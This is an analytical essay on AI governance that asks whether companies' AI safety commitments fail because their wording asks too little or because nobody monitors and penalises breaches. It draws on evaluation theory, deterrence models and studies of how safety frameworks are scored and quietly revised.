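# Telling ineffective AI safety commitments apart from unenforced ones

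## From a written safety commitment to a change in company behaviour

AI safety commitments are rules for how companies develop, test and release AI, meant to limit the harm that the most capable systems could do. Some are promises to governments, others are company policies, and a few are now law. They cover matters such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft, and reporting serious accidents to the authorities.

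Sometimes a company makes a safety commitment and, a year later, nobody outside can point to anything it does differently. There are two main explanations. The commitment may be *ineffective*, meaning that it would not have changed the company's behaviour even if someone had caught and penalised every breach. Or it may be *unenforced*, meaning that it would have changed behaviour if someone had caught and penalised breaches, but nobody did. Enforcement requires both monitoring, which is checking whether the company keeps the commitment, and sanctions, which are the consequences the company faces when someone finds a breach. Either can be missing.

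### Three kinds of rule

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the US government. These are the best-known example of voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty attached. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to "red-team" their models (have people attack them to find faults), share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The government described the promises as "only a first step in developing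 and enforcing binding obligations". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the government never set up a way to monitor them. The government did not undo the promises when it later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company states which AI capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own before a summit in France in early 2025, if they had not already done so. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the frameworks were to set out when a severe risk would be intolerable, and the companies promised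 to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below that level. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the text, which also allows companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) finds that these frameworks usually have four parts: an account of how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, tests for the relevant abilities, safeguards to match the results, and internal procedures to make sure that people follow the framework. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

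California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is mainly a disclosure mandate, a law that obliges companies to publish or report information. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States; the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), also goes a little beyond disclosure by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The company must therefore obey a document whose contents it largely chooses. The legislature noted in its findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Any later estimate of what the law changed will have to subtract what those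 companies were doing anyway.

### Six steps between the text and a safer model

Any of these rules must pass six steps to make anybody safer. The wording must require something, a situation must arise in which the requirement applies, the company must act, someone must be able to see whether it acted, a breach must have bad consequences for the company, and the action must lower the risk. The order is logical more than chronological, because a company that expects inspectors and fines takes them into account in advance, so visibility and consequences have much of their effect before any breach.

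Weak wording is easy to find in the White House text. In the seventh promise, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to advancing safety research, and it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly breach it. The promise on model weights is firmer because it limits access to people whose job requires it. A company that gave every employee access would clearly break that promise.

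A firm requirement still has no effect if the condition that triggers it is never met. Where the July 2023 promises mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than any the industry had released at the time. A company that always stayed six months behind the leader could keep releasing models that the promises didn't cover. Wang and colleagues report that in September 2023 the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model. That change brings in companies that trail the leader, but it leaves out any release weaker than the company's own best. In a safety framework the trigger is usually a capability threshold, and the company typically runs the tests that show whether a model has reached it.

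Once a company has made a written commitment, it has to carry it out. It might not do so because of bad faith, but *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, points to more ordinary reasons: inertia, unclear mandates, and ethical goals that are left out of how a firm measures performance. A company can also comply fully without changing its behaviour because it was already doing what the rule requires, in which case the rule has no effect.

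Some promises are much easier for outsiders to check than others. They can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but they can hardly check whether it has a working programme for detecting disloyal insiders, which the company has good security reasons not to describe. Wang and colleagues gave 16 companies an average score of 53%, but could count only what the companies had chosen to disclose. California legislators removed a requirement for independent audits, due to start in 2030, from SB 53 in response to opposition to the bill, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

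A company may pay nothing for a breach that everyone can see. Breaking a voluntary promise brings it some embarrassment, and perhaps trouble with its staff or customers. SB 53 adds a civil penalty, which the state's Attorney General enforces. The diagnosis also depends on the size of the penalty. If the maximum fine is so low that a company would rather pay it every time than comply, the rule is ineffective even if the state catches every breach, and the fault lies in the text of the law.

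Finally, the action has to work. A company can run every test its framework prescribes, find nothing alarming and release the model, even though it tested for the wrong thing. Alaga and colleagues wrote in 2024 that efforts to connect such tests with what people could do with a model in the real world were "still nascent".

A safety commitment is ineffective if its wording or trigger is faulty, and unenforced if violations go unseen or have no consequences. When the company itself judges whether the trigger has occurred, outsiders need an independent check to tell a wrong judgment from a rule that does not yet apply. The company's inaction alone doesn't show whether the commitment is ineffective, unenforced or not yet triggered.

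### Apples that nobody ate

Evaluators of social programmes have faced a similar problem for decades. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, an essay on the evaluation scholar, traces the usual answer to Suchman's 1967 distinction between implementation failure and theory failure. In an implementation failure, staff do not carry out the programme as planned, while in a theory failure they do, but the idea of how it would bring about change is wrong.

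Funnell and Rogers (2011), in *The Essence of Program Theory*, illustrate the distinction with an example about apples. Suppose a programme based on the proverb "an apple a day keeps the doctor away" delivers seven apples a week to each participant, while a control group waits to receive them. At the end, the two groups are equally healthy. An evaluator who recorded only the programme and people's final health cannot tell why. Apples may do no good, the participants may not have eaten them, or the apples may have been too small or unripe.

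The remedy is to write down the chain of events by which the programme should work and measure each link. Suppose a programme gives people apples to improve their health by raising their vitamin C. If no apples arrived, the implementation failed. If people ate the apples and their vitamin C stayed flat, the theory failed at an early link. If vitamin C rose but health did not improve, the theory failed at a later link. If health improved without a rise in vitamin C, apples work by some other route, perhaps by replacing potato chips.

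The case where apples are delivered but not eaten is hard to classify. Funnell and Rogers first offer it as an example of a programme that may not have been implemented properly. A few pages later they treat it as a fault in the theory of how to get people to change their habits, and their summary table labels it separately as "engagement or adherence failure".

That ambiguity matters here because uneaten apples are the example's closest match to a commitment that a company signs and then ignores. Whether ignoring a commitment counts as bad implementation depends on what the plan included. If a law provides for inspectors and the state never hires them, someone has failed to carry out the plan. The White House plan included no inspectors. The government got the signatures it wanted, so if a signatory then changed nothing, the fault lay in the theory that a public promise is enough to change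 a company's behaviour. An evaluator could therefore classify the law and the White House commitments differently, even if neither was enforced.

### Policy, practice and purpose

Scholars of organisations make a similar distinction. They use the term *decoupling* when an organisation's formal policies differ from its daily work. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this familiar gap has drawn attention away from a gap between means and ends, which they consider more common and more consequential. In the second case, the organisation carries out the policy, but the practice has little to do with the policy's purpose.

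Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both gaps by interviewing the leaders of 200 nonprofit organisations around San Francisco, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some organisations adopted planning as a symbol and did not put it into practice, which the researchers attribute to a lack of will or capacity. Others planned routinely, but the planning had only a loose connection with their main goals. They note that auditing can also become detached in this way, when an organisation sets up audit committees and appoints audit officers who have little connection with its core work. An AI company would be in that position if it had a large compliance department and thorough reports but kept them separate from its decisions about what to train and when to release it.

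Neither pair of terms lines up neatly with the difference between ineffective and unenforced rules.

| What happens | In evaluation research | In the study of organisations | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule requires only what the company already did | Theory failure: the rule could not cause a change | No gap between policy and practice | Ineffective |
| The rule requires something new, the company ignores it, and nobody notices or nothing follows | Implementation failure if the plan included checks; otherwise arguably theory failure | Gap between policy and practice | Unenforced, if checks and penalties would have changed its behaviour |
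| The company does something new and the risk stays where it was | Theory failure at a later link | Gap between practice and purpose | Neither: the rule changed behaviour |

An observer who looks only for a gap between policy and practice will find no problem with a rule that requires nothing new, because the company already complies with it. The term "theory failure" does not distinguish such a rule from one that changed a company's conduct a great deal but made nobody safer.

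Alaga and colleagues grade a framework's effectiveness by whether it would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. They judge separately whether the company will follow it (adherence) and whether third parties can vouch for its effectiveness or the company's adherence (assurance). A framework could get top marks for effectiveness in this sense and still be ineffective as a rule, if the company would have taken the same precautions without it.

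### What each diagnosis calls for

An unenforced rule needs inspectors and penalties. An ineffective one needs to be rewritten, or repealed if nobody can find wording that would constrain companies. Confusing the two leads to remedies that don't work. Inspectors who check a promise to advance safety research will find every company compliant, and the companies can then cite that official finding. If legislators instead rewrite a sound rule that nobody was checking, companies can ignore the new text as easily as the old one.

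More checking creates problems of its own where the link between an activity and its goal is obscure. Bromley and Powell expect organisations under that kind of scrutiny to become more complex internally, to reform themselves continually, and often to divert resources from their core goals. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, goes further and argues that the gap between policy and practice trades off against the gap between practice and purpose, so closing the first can widen the second. Wijen studies voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels on fish and timber. When outsiders can't easily see what companies do, the people who set a standard write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. Those rules secure compliance, but they work poorly for problems with tangled causes and leave companies little room for judgment.

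This argument is theoretical, and the studies of sustainability standards that Wijen cites found effects ranging from real improvement to none or worse. Still, the same problem seems likely to arise in AI safety. If a legislator replaces "manage catastrophic risk" with "run these five tests before release", an inspector can quickly check compliance, but the company will run those five tests whether or not they are still the right ones.

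## Why both failures look the same when nobody is checking

Whether a failing rule needs inspectors or needs to be rewritten depends on what the company would do if somebody checked. We can't learn that from a record of what it did while nobody was checking, however long the record is. Some simple notation helps explain why.

Let Y(r, m) be the conduct that a rule targets, such as the share of new models that a company tests for dangerous abilities before release. Here r is 1 if the rule exists and 0 if it doesn't, and m is 1 if someone detects and penalises breaches and 0 if nobody does. Each company has four possible values of Y, one for each combination of r and m, which statisticians call "potential outcomes". *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012) explains how to use them when an experiment varies several yes-or-no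 factors at once.

The effect of the rule is a difference between two of these values, and it depends on whether anyone enforces it:

- without enforcement, the effect is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0);
- with enforcement, the effect is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1).

If the rule is ineffective, both differences are zero. If it is unenforced, only the difference without enforcement is zero. This is a simplification, because some companies keep promises that nobody checks, so an unenforced rule may have a small effect in practice. Some invented figures for the share of models tested illustrate the problem.

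| | Y(0,0): no rule, no enforcement | Y(1,0): rule only | Y(0,1): scrutiny only | Y(1,1): rule and enforcement | Rule's effect without enforcement | Rule's effect with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective rule | 40% | 40% | 55% | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| Unenforced rule | 40% | 40% | 55% | 90% | 0 | 35 points |

The two rows differ only where there is a rule and someone enforces it, and a researcher who studies a period without enforcement never sees that case. Another ten years of data without enforcement, or another hundred companies, would make the estimate of the 40% more precise but wouldn't help estimate the 90%.

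Most of the evidence on AI safety commitments comes from periods with little or no checking. Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories when no official was monitoring them. For companies' own safety frameworks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside assessments of compliance as limited so far, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and standardised external audits don't exist.

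Even the effect of a commitment without enforcement has to be inferred. We can't observe the same company in the same year both with and without the commitment, so at least one of the two outcomes is always missing. Dasgupta and colleagues treat a unit as an object at a particular point in time, which makes last year's company, strictly speaking, a different unit from this year's. A before-and-after comparison uses last year's company as a stand-in for this year's company without the commitment. That is risky for AI companies, which can double in size or change their whole product line between the two dates. Difference-in-differences estimates can reduce this risk by using other companies to estimate what would have happened without the commitment.

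The framework also assumes that a company's conduct depends only on the rule and checks it faces itself. But AI companies race each other, so one may well cut its testing because a rival faces no rule. An estimate that leaves this out can be too high or too low.

In a factorial experiment, an unenforced rule appears as an interaction, because the rule works only in combination with enforcement. The standard "main effect" of the rule is the average of its effects with and without enforcement. For the unenforced rule in the table, that average is (0 + 35) / 2 = 17.5 points, which doesn't describe the rule's effect in either condition.

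### Scrutiny without a rule

Y(0,1) stands for a company that faces the same inspectors and publicity but has no rule for the inspectors to apply, so it can't breach one.

It matters because the easiest thing to study is a change in checking while the rule stays the same, as in the experiments that raised monitoring in pollution control. Such a study compares Y(1,1) with Y(1,0). In the table, the company with the ineffective rule goes from 40% to 55% when the inspectors arrive. Someone who saw only that rise could easily conclude that the rule had been fine all along and had merely lacked enforcement. In fact the whole rise comes from being watched. Written out, the comparison mixes two things:

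Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) = [rule's effect with enforcement − rule's effect without it] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

The last bracket is the effect of scrutiny alone. A researcher has to subtract it, or show that it is small, before crediting the rule with an effect.

The effect of being watched isn't always small. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a four-year study in the intensive care unit of a private hospital in São Paulo, where electronic sensors in two rooms measured how often staff cleaned their hands when they should. The sensors recorded compliance of 70.6% while human observers were also present and 40.3% when they were absent, the latter across more than 26,000 opportunities. The sensors ran around the clock, so night shifts may account for some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all 30 points. Because staff had the same duty to wash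 in both conditions, the comparison can't separate the effect of the rule from the discomfort of being watched.

One case in AI comes closer to scrutiny without a rule behind it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their data, computing power, risks and users. Its team has no legal power and can only publish the results. For the second edition, in May 2024, the team asked companies to submit reports. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the developers released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, either in those reports or by updating their documentation in response to the scoring. US law didn't require them to publish most of it. Because the disclosures came out of the scoring process itself, they are fairly good evidence that scrutiny alone led the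 companies to reveal more.

The effect may not have lasted. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. These averages are hard to compare because the team changed how it collected information in 2024, then revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI in 2025. Still, some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs was one of the three top scorers in 2025, but it no longer disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had disclosed in 2024.

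The 2025 edition scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If they are right, scrutiny without a rule leads companies to make some easy disclosures but no more than that.

### What a breach costs

So far m has been a single switch. Splitting it into monitoring and sanctions requires a view of how a company decides. Let c be the extra cost of complying, p the chance that someone detects a breach, and S the sanction that follows. Let b be any benefit of complying that doesn't depend on a check, such as a better reputation with customers. A company that complies pays c and gains b. A company that breaches expects to lose p times S. So the company complies if

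c ≤ pS + b

If detected violations often go unpunished, because the regulator has no lawyers or only sends a letter, p has to be the probability that a violation is both detected and penalized. Reputational damage that a company suffers only if it is caught belongs in S, not b.

The reasoning goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which applied economists' ordinary analysis of choice to law-breaking. On this account, a person breaks the law if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Criminals may have the same basic motives as other people, but their costs and benefits differ. Offences fall when either the probability of conviction or the punishment rises. Becker groups all other influences, including a person's legal income and general willingness to break the law, into a third variable.

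Multiplying p by S assumes the company is indifferent to risk, so that a 1% chance of a $100 million fine counts as much as a certain fine of $1 million. Becker shows that someone who dislikes risk responds more to a rise in the punishment, while someone who likes risk responds more to a rise in the chance of conviction. Judges and others with experience of the courts tend to say that the chance of conviction matters more, which in his theory implies that offenders like risk.

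The theory also implies that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few, because police and courts cost money while fines cost society almost nothing. A legislature that caps fines rules out this policy and must then pay for detection.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same inequality to India's data-protection law. In its example, complying costs a company 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million), the maximum fine is 250 crore, and reputational damage adds another 100 crore. With a 15% chance that a breach occurs and ends in a sanction, defecting costs an expected 52.5 crore. The company would comply if that chance were above about 2.9%. The book concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. That holds for these illustrative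 numbers, but if compliance cost 400 crore, even guaranteed detection would not be enough to make the company comply.

Detection can deter cheating without being near certain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models rival countries that agree to restrain AI development and might secretly break the agreement. In its worked example, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating, although inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find anything. But a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time, and reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, by the model's formula.

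Monitoring also burdens the participants in that model, and above a certain level they prefer not to join. The same limit applies to voluntary commitments. Fewer companies might sign a voluntary promise if a government attached intrusive inspections to it.

The benefit b can come from the market. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they pay more for access to a safer one. The provider invests in safety to charge that higher price. Competition among those businesses generally increases the investment. The paper assumes that fines and audits are perfectly enforced, which amounts to setting p at 1.

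The effect of a rule requiring safety testing depends on whether companies would be rewarded for testing without it. If customers would reward testing anyway, and the reward covers the cost, the company already tests and the rule changes nothing. If the reward comes only from keeping a public promise, the promise can change behaviour even without an inspector. Supporters of voluntary commitments are counting on the second possibility.

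### A fine of one million dollars

Suppose that the sanction is $1 million and b is zero. That is the maximum penalty for a single violation of California's SB 53, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*, an explainer by a privacy think tank. The chance of detection may be low. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The compliance costs in the following cases are invented.

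The first case is a company that already does everything the rule requires, so c is zero. It complies fully whatever the chance of detection, even zero. But the rule has no effect, because Y(1,0) equals Y(0,0) and Y(1,1) equals Y(0,1).

Now suppose compliance costs $0.3 million, perhaps for an outside team to run some tests. If the chance of detection is 0.05, the expected fine is $50,000 and the company breaches. If the chance is 0.5, the expected fine is $500,000 and the company complies. The company switches from breach to compliance at 0.3. Only the chance of detection changes, while the text of the rule and the size of the fine stay the same, so the rule fails below 0.3 only because it is unenforced.

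In the final case, compliance costs $20 million, which a company might lose by holding back a profitable model for a few weeks. Breaching would cost the company only $1 million even if detection were certain, so it breaches and pays regardless of how closely it is monitored.

The $20 million rule meets the literal definition of ineffective, but its wording may be clear and demanding, and redrafting the requirement would achieve nothing. A bigger fine would help. It would need to be $20 million if detection is certain, $40 million if the chance of detection is 0.5, and $400 million if it is 0.05. The problem is therefore that the penalty is too small, not that the text requires nothing new or that nobody checks compliance. How the state counts violations also matters, because a company that faced twenty separate charges for the same conduct could owe $20 million under the existing cap.

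When the chance of detection is 0.05, all three companies act exactly as they would have without the rule, so an outsider who measures the change in their behavior gets zero for each one.

### Full compliance and easy music

An outsider who measures compliance instead of change can make a worse mistake, which is to count a rule that required no change as a success. In a long debate among scholars of international relations, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom disputed the views of what they call the "managerial" school, a group of political scientists and lawyers who had found that states mostly comply with their treaties although hardly anybody enforces them. The managerial school inferred that enforcement matters little, and that dispute resolution, technical help and transparency are better ways to get compliance.

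Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept the finding but not the inference drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either district and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier pieces. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the music, the number of mistakes is little evidence of whether the cuts did harm.

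States choose their treaties, and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore try to estimate a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth, like the effect of a rule, is counterfactual, and they admit that their methods are crude.

They also use a model to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two states start with tariffs of 100% and can agree to cut them. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a state that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%. In the notation above, c rises with depth, so pS must rise too.

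Each AI company writes its own safety framework, so it can choose commitments that are easy to keep. A high rate of compliance with such frameworks would therefore be weak evidence that they constrain anyone, and weak evidence that AI companies will keep harder promises without enforcement.

The managerial school has a point against the deterrence condition itself. Its members trace most breaches to unclear treaty language, limited capacity and changed circumstances rather than deliberate defiance. A company whose security team is too small to protect its model weights may not have considered the fine. The model can account for this if we treat the cost of compliance as very high for now, but doing so obscures the practical advice, which is to give the company time or help. Inspections followed by fines might change little at such a company, and an observer could wrongly blame the wording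 of the rule.

### How far a null result should move an observer

A null result is a finding of no change. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees one should multiply their prior odds that the rule is ineffective rather than unenforced by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of a null result if the rule is ineffective divided by the probability of a null result if the rule is unenforced.

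When nobody monitors the company, a null result is about equally probable whether the commitment is ineffective or unenforced, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An observer who began at even odds stays there, even after ten null results from the same unmonitored company.

Credible inspection helps tell the two failures apart. Suppose inspectors with real access, backed by real penalties, spend a year at the company. Suppose also that the probability of its conduct staying the same is 0.9 if the rule is ineffective and 0.2 if it was merely unenforced. If conduct doesn't change, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so an observer who started at even odds should put about 82% on the rule being ineffective. If conduct does change, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.8, and the same observer should put about 89% on the rule having lacked enforcement.

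The probabilities are invented, but there are reasons they aren't 1 and 0. Conduct might change under an ineffective rule because scrutiny itself affects conduct, and it might stay the same under an unenforced rule because the inspectors missed the breaches or the company needed longer to adapt.

How much a null shows depends mostly on the quality of the inspection. If the inspectors only read documents that the company selects for them, an unenforced rule might produce a null with a probability of 0.7. The ratio then falls to about 1.3, which moves even odds only to 56%. EGAP's *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments on governance, gives an example from schools. A programme offers counselling to reduce absence, and absence doesn't fall. But the students with the greatest needs never met a counsellor, in part because they didn't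 trust adults at the school, so the null shows little about what counselling can do. An inspection of an AI company shows similarly little if nobody there will talk frankly to the inspector.

The 82% figure also assumes that there are only two possible explanations. A third is that the fine for breaking the rule is too small. If inspection would also produce a null result with probability 0.9 in that case, and an observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third, a null result makes it 45% likely that the rule's text requires nothing new, 45% likely that the fine is too small, and 10% likely that monitoring is lacking. The inspection makes a lack of monitoring unlikely but doesn't help distinguish between the other two explanations.

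Inspectors can tell a company that was already doing what the rule requires from one that prefers to pay the fine, even if neither changes its conduct, because they find compliance at the first and repeated breaches at the second. An inspection programme that publishes only the change in conduct or only the level of compliance therefore leaves out useful evidence.

### What each diagnosis predicts

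A regulator can learn more by changing one thing at a time than from any single observation. The table below applies when everything else stays the same and the researcher has already subtracted the effect of scrutiny alone. For the two faults of wording, it applies only when the regulator also has working checks and adequate penalties.

Higher sanctions can partly make up for poor monitoring. The company with compliance costs of $0.3 million and a detection chance of 0.05 would comply if the fine rose from $1 million to $6 million. If the chance of detection is zero, no fine is large enough. With a vague rule, a much larger fine may have some effect, because a company that can't tell what counts as a violation may act more cautiously.

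Tighter wording usually makes a rule harder to comply with. That is the purpose if the rule was too easy, but if the penalty was already too light, it makes breaking the rule more attractive.

| Diagnosis | If monitoring rises | If sanctions rise | If the wording is tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already satisfied | No change; inspectors find compliance | No change | Conduct changes, provided that the penalties outweigh the new cost |
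| Too vague | No change; inspectors can't establish a breach | Little change, perhaps some extra caution | Conduct changes, provided that the penalties outweigh the new cost |
| Unmonitored | Conduct changes; early inspections find breaches | No change if detection is impossible; otherwise change only after a large increase | No change; the company ignores the new text as well |
| Too lightly penalised | No change; inspectors keep finding breaches | Conduct changes once pS + b reaches c | No change, or more breaches |

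## Commitments whose wording asks too little

A rule fails because of its wording if it requires only what a company already does or is too vague for anyone to break. A careful reader can often find these faults without inspecting the company. Companies' own safety frameworks can fail in another way, because each company can change the text it has to follow.

### Tests that need no inspector

Comparing a commitment with what the company was already doing when it signed shows whether the commitment requires anything new. Downs and colleagues suggest this test for treaties, using the situation at signing, or the trend just before it, as a rough estimate of what states would have done anyway. By that standard, some famous agreements required little. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, when the United States was building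 none and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had begun. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, most of the cuts came before states had ratified it.

An outsider can make the same comparison for an AI company using its older model reports and policy pages. However, this comparison can understate a rule's effect. A promise to keep running a test that the company already runs changes nothing this year, but it could constrain the company in two years if the test has become slow or embarrassing by then.

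One way to test a commitment for vagueness is to ask two people separately to describe an act that would break it. If neither can, or if each rejects the other's example, an inspector would also struggle to establish a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, quotes an example from two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. In version 2.0, the company promised that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, "will be updated" through red-teaming and new analysis of threats. Never updating the document would break that promise. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and it is hard to think of anything that would breach that. Even if two outsiders agree on what a commitment means, the company may read it differently, as in the dispute over OpenAI's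 wording and its model GPT-5.3-Codex.

A company has the power to rewrite a commitment if it could have avoided a breach by publishing a new version the day before. With a safety framework, it usually could. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a company covered by California's SB 53 must publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change.

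The option to rewrite a commitment changes the deterrence condition. Let k be the harm to a company from publishing a weaker version, mostly through bad press and unhappy staff. The company can comply at a net cost of c − b, breach at an expected penalty of pS, or rewrite the commitment at a loss of k. It complies only if c − b exceeds neither pS nor k. If k is close to zero, even certain detection and an enormous fine won't hold the company to a costly commitment.

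### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept their promise at Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, and 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly full treatment. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

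The criteria carry different weights within an area, but the four areas count equally. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the average of its 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four areas. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and point out that older industries took decades to develop these practices. But a company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better without developing anything new.

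Vague wording accounts for part of the shortfall. All twelve companies score below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. They refer to "severe" or "acceptable" risk without specifying what would qualify. Most hedge their promises to pause development with phrases such as "as appropriate". They do better at setting out how they decide whether a model may go ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. The study finds that the vagueness makes it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

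The scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company scores well for a detailed document even if it ignores it, and careful habits don't make up for a thin one. xAI, for instance, released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and tests), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The criteria also reward a company for having a process, however poor, so a company gets credit for a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

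A framework can also score high without changing what the company does. A long framework that only describes existing routines could outscore a short one with a single demanding promise.

Half of the frameworks have changed since SaferAI scored them. The table lists the scores next to the newer versions in Zhu's collection, which runs to July 2026.

| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Newer versions by July 2026 |
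|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Five, from February to July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 33% | None |
| G42 | 24% | None |
| Meta | 21% | April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | 18% | February 2026 |
| Amazon | 18% | None |
| xAI | 16% | December 2025 and June 2026 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | None |
| Magic | 11% | None |
| Naver | 10% | July 2026 |
| Cohere | 8% | None |

Some of the changes affect a framework's central commitments. For models above its "high" risk threshold, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" and noted the change in its changelog. Microsoft used to promise to discuss how its framework might need to improve every six months, and now promises to do so every twelve.

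### Changes that companies do not mention

How much a company suffers for weakening a promise depends partly on whether anyone notices. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure how much a reader could learn about such changes from the companies' own announcements. Zhu collected 43 files of the twelve companies' frameworks, nine related documents, and whatever each company published about each revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Most files came from the companies' websites and the rest mainly from the Internet Archive. Zhu recorded a digital fingerprint of each file so that later readers can tell if a company replaces it. Meta, for example, had replaced its framework by late March 2025 without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that only match the most advanced ones.

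Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, as is dropping an item from a list that begins with "including", but new wording with the same force is not.

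For eight of the twelve pairs, the company published some account of the revision. The other four all belong to xAI, which published none. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes, and for each one Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 118 changes (30%), the account gave no indication. For another 134 (34%), it mentioned the commitment or its group, but not what had happened to it. The strict measure counts the account as silent in both cases, which gives 64% (95% interval 59% to 69%). The lenient measure counts only the first case.

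Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. When the 173 new commitments are included, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. On the strict measure, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). On the lenient measure the gap nearly disappears (33% against 30%), which suggests that companies describe weakenings loosely more often than they omit them.

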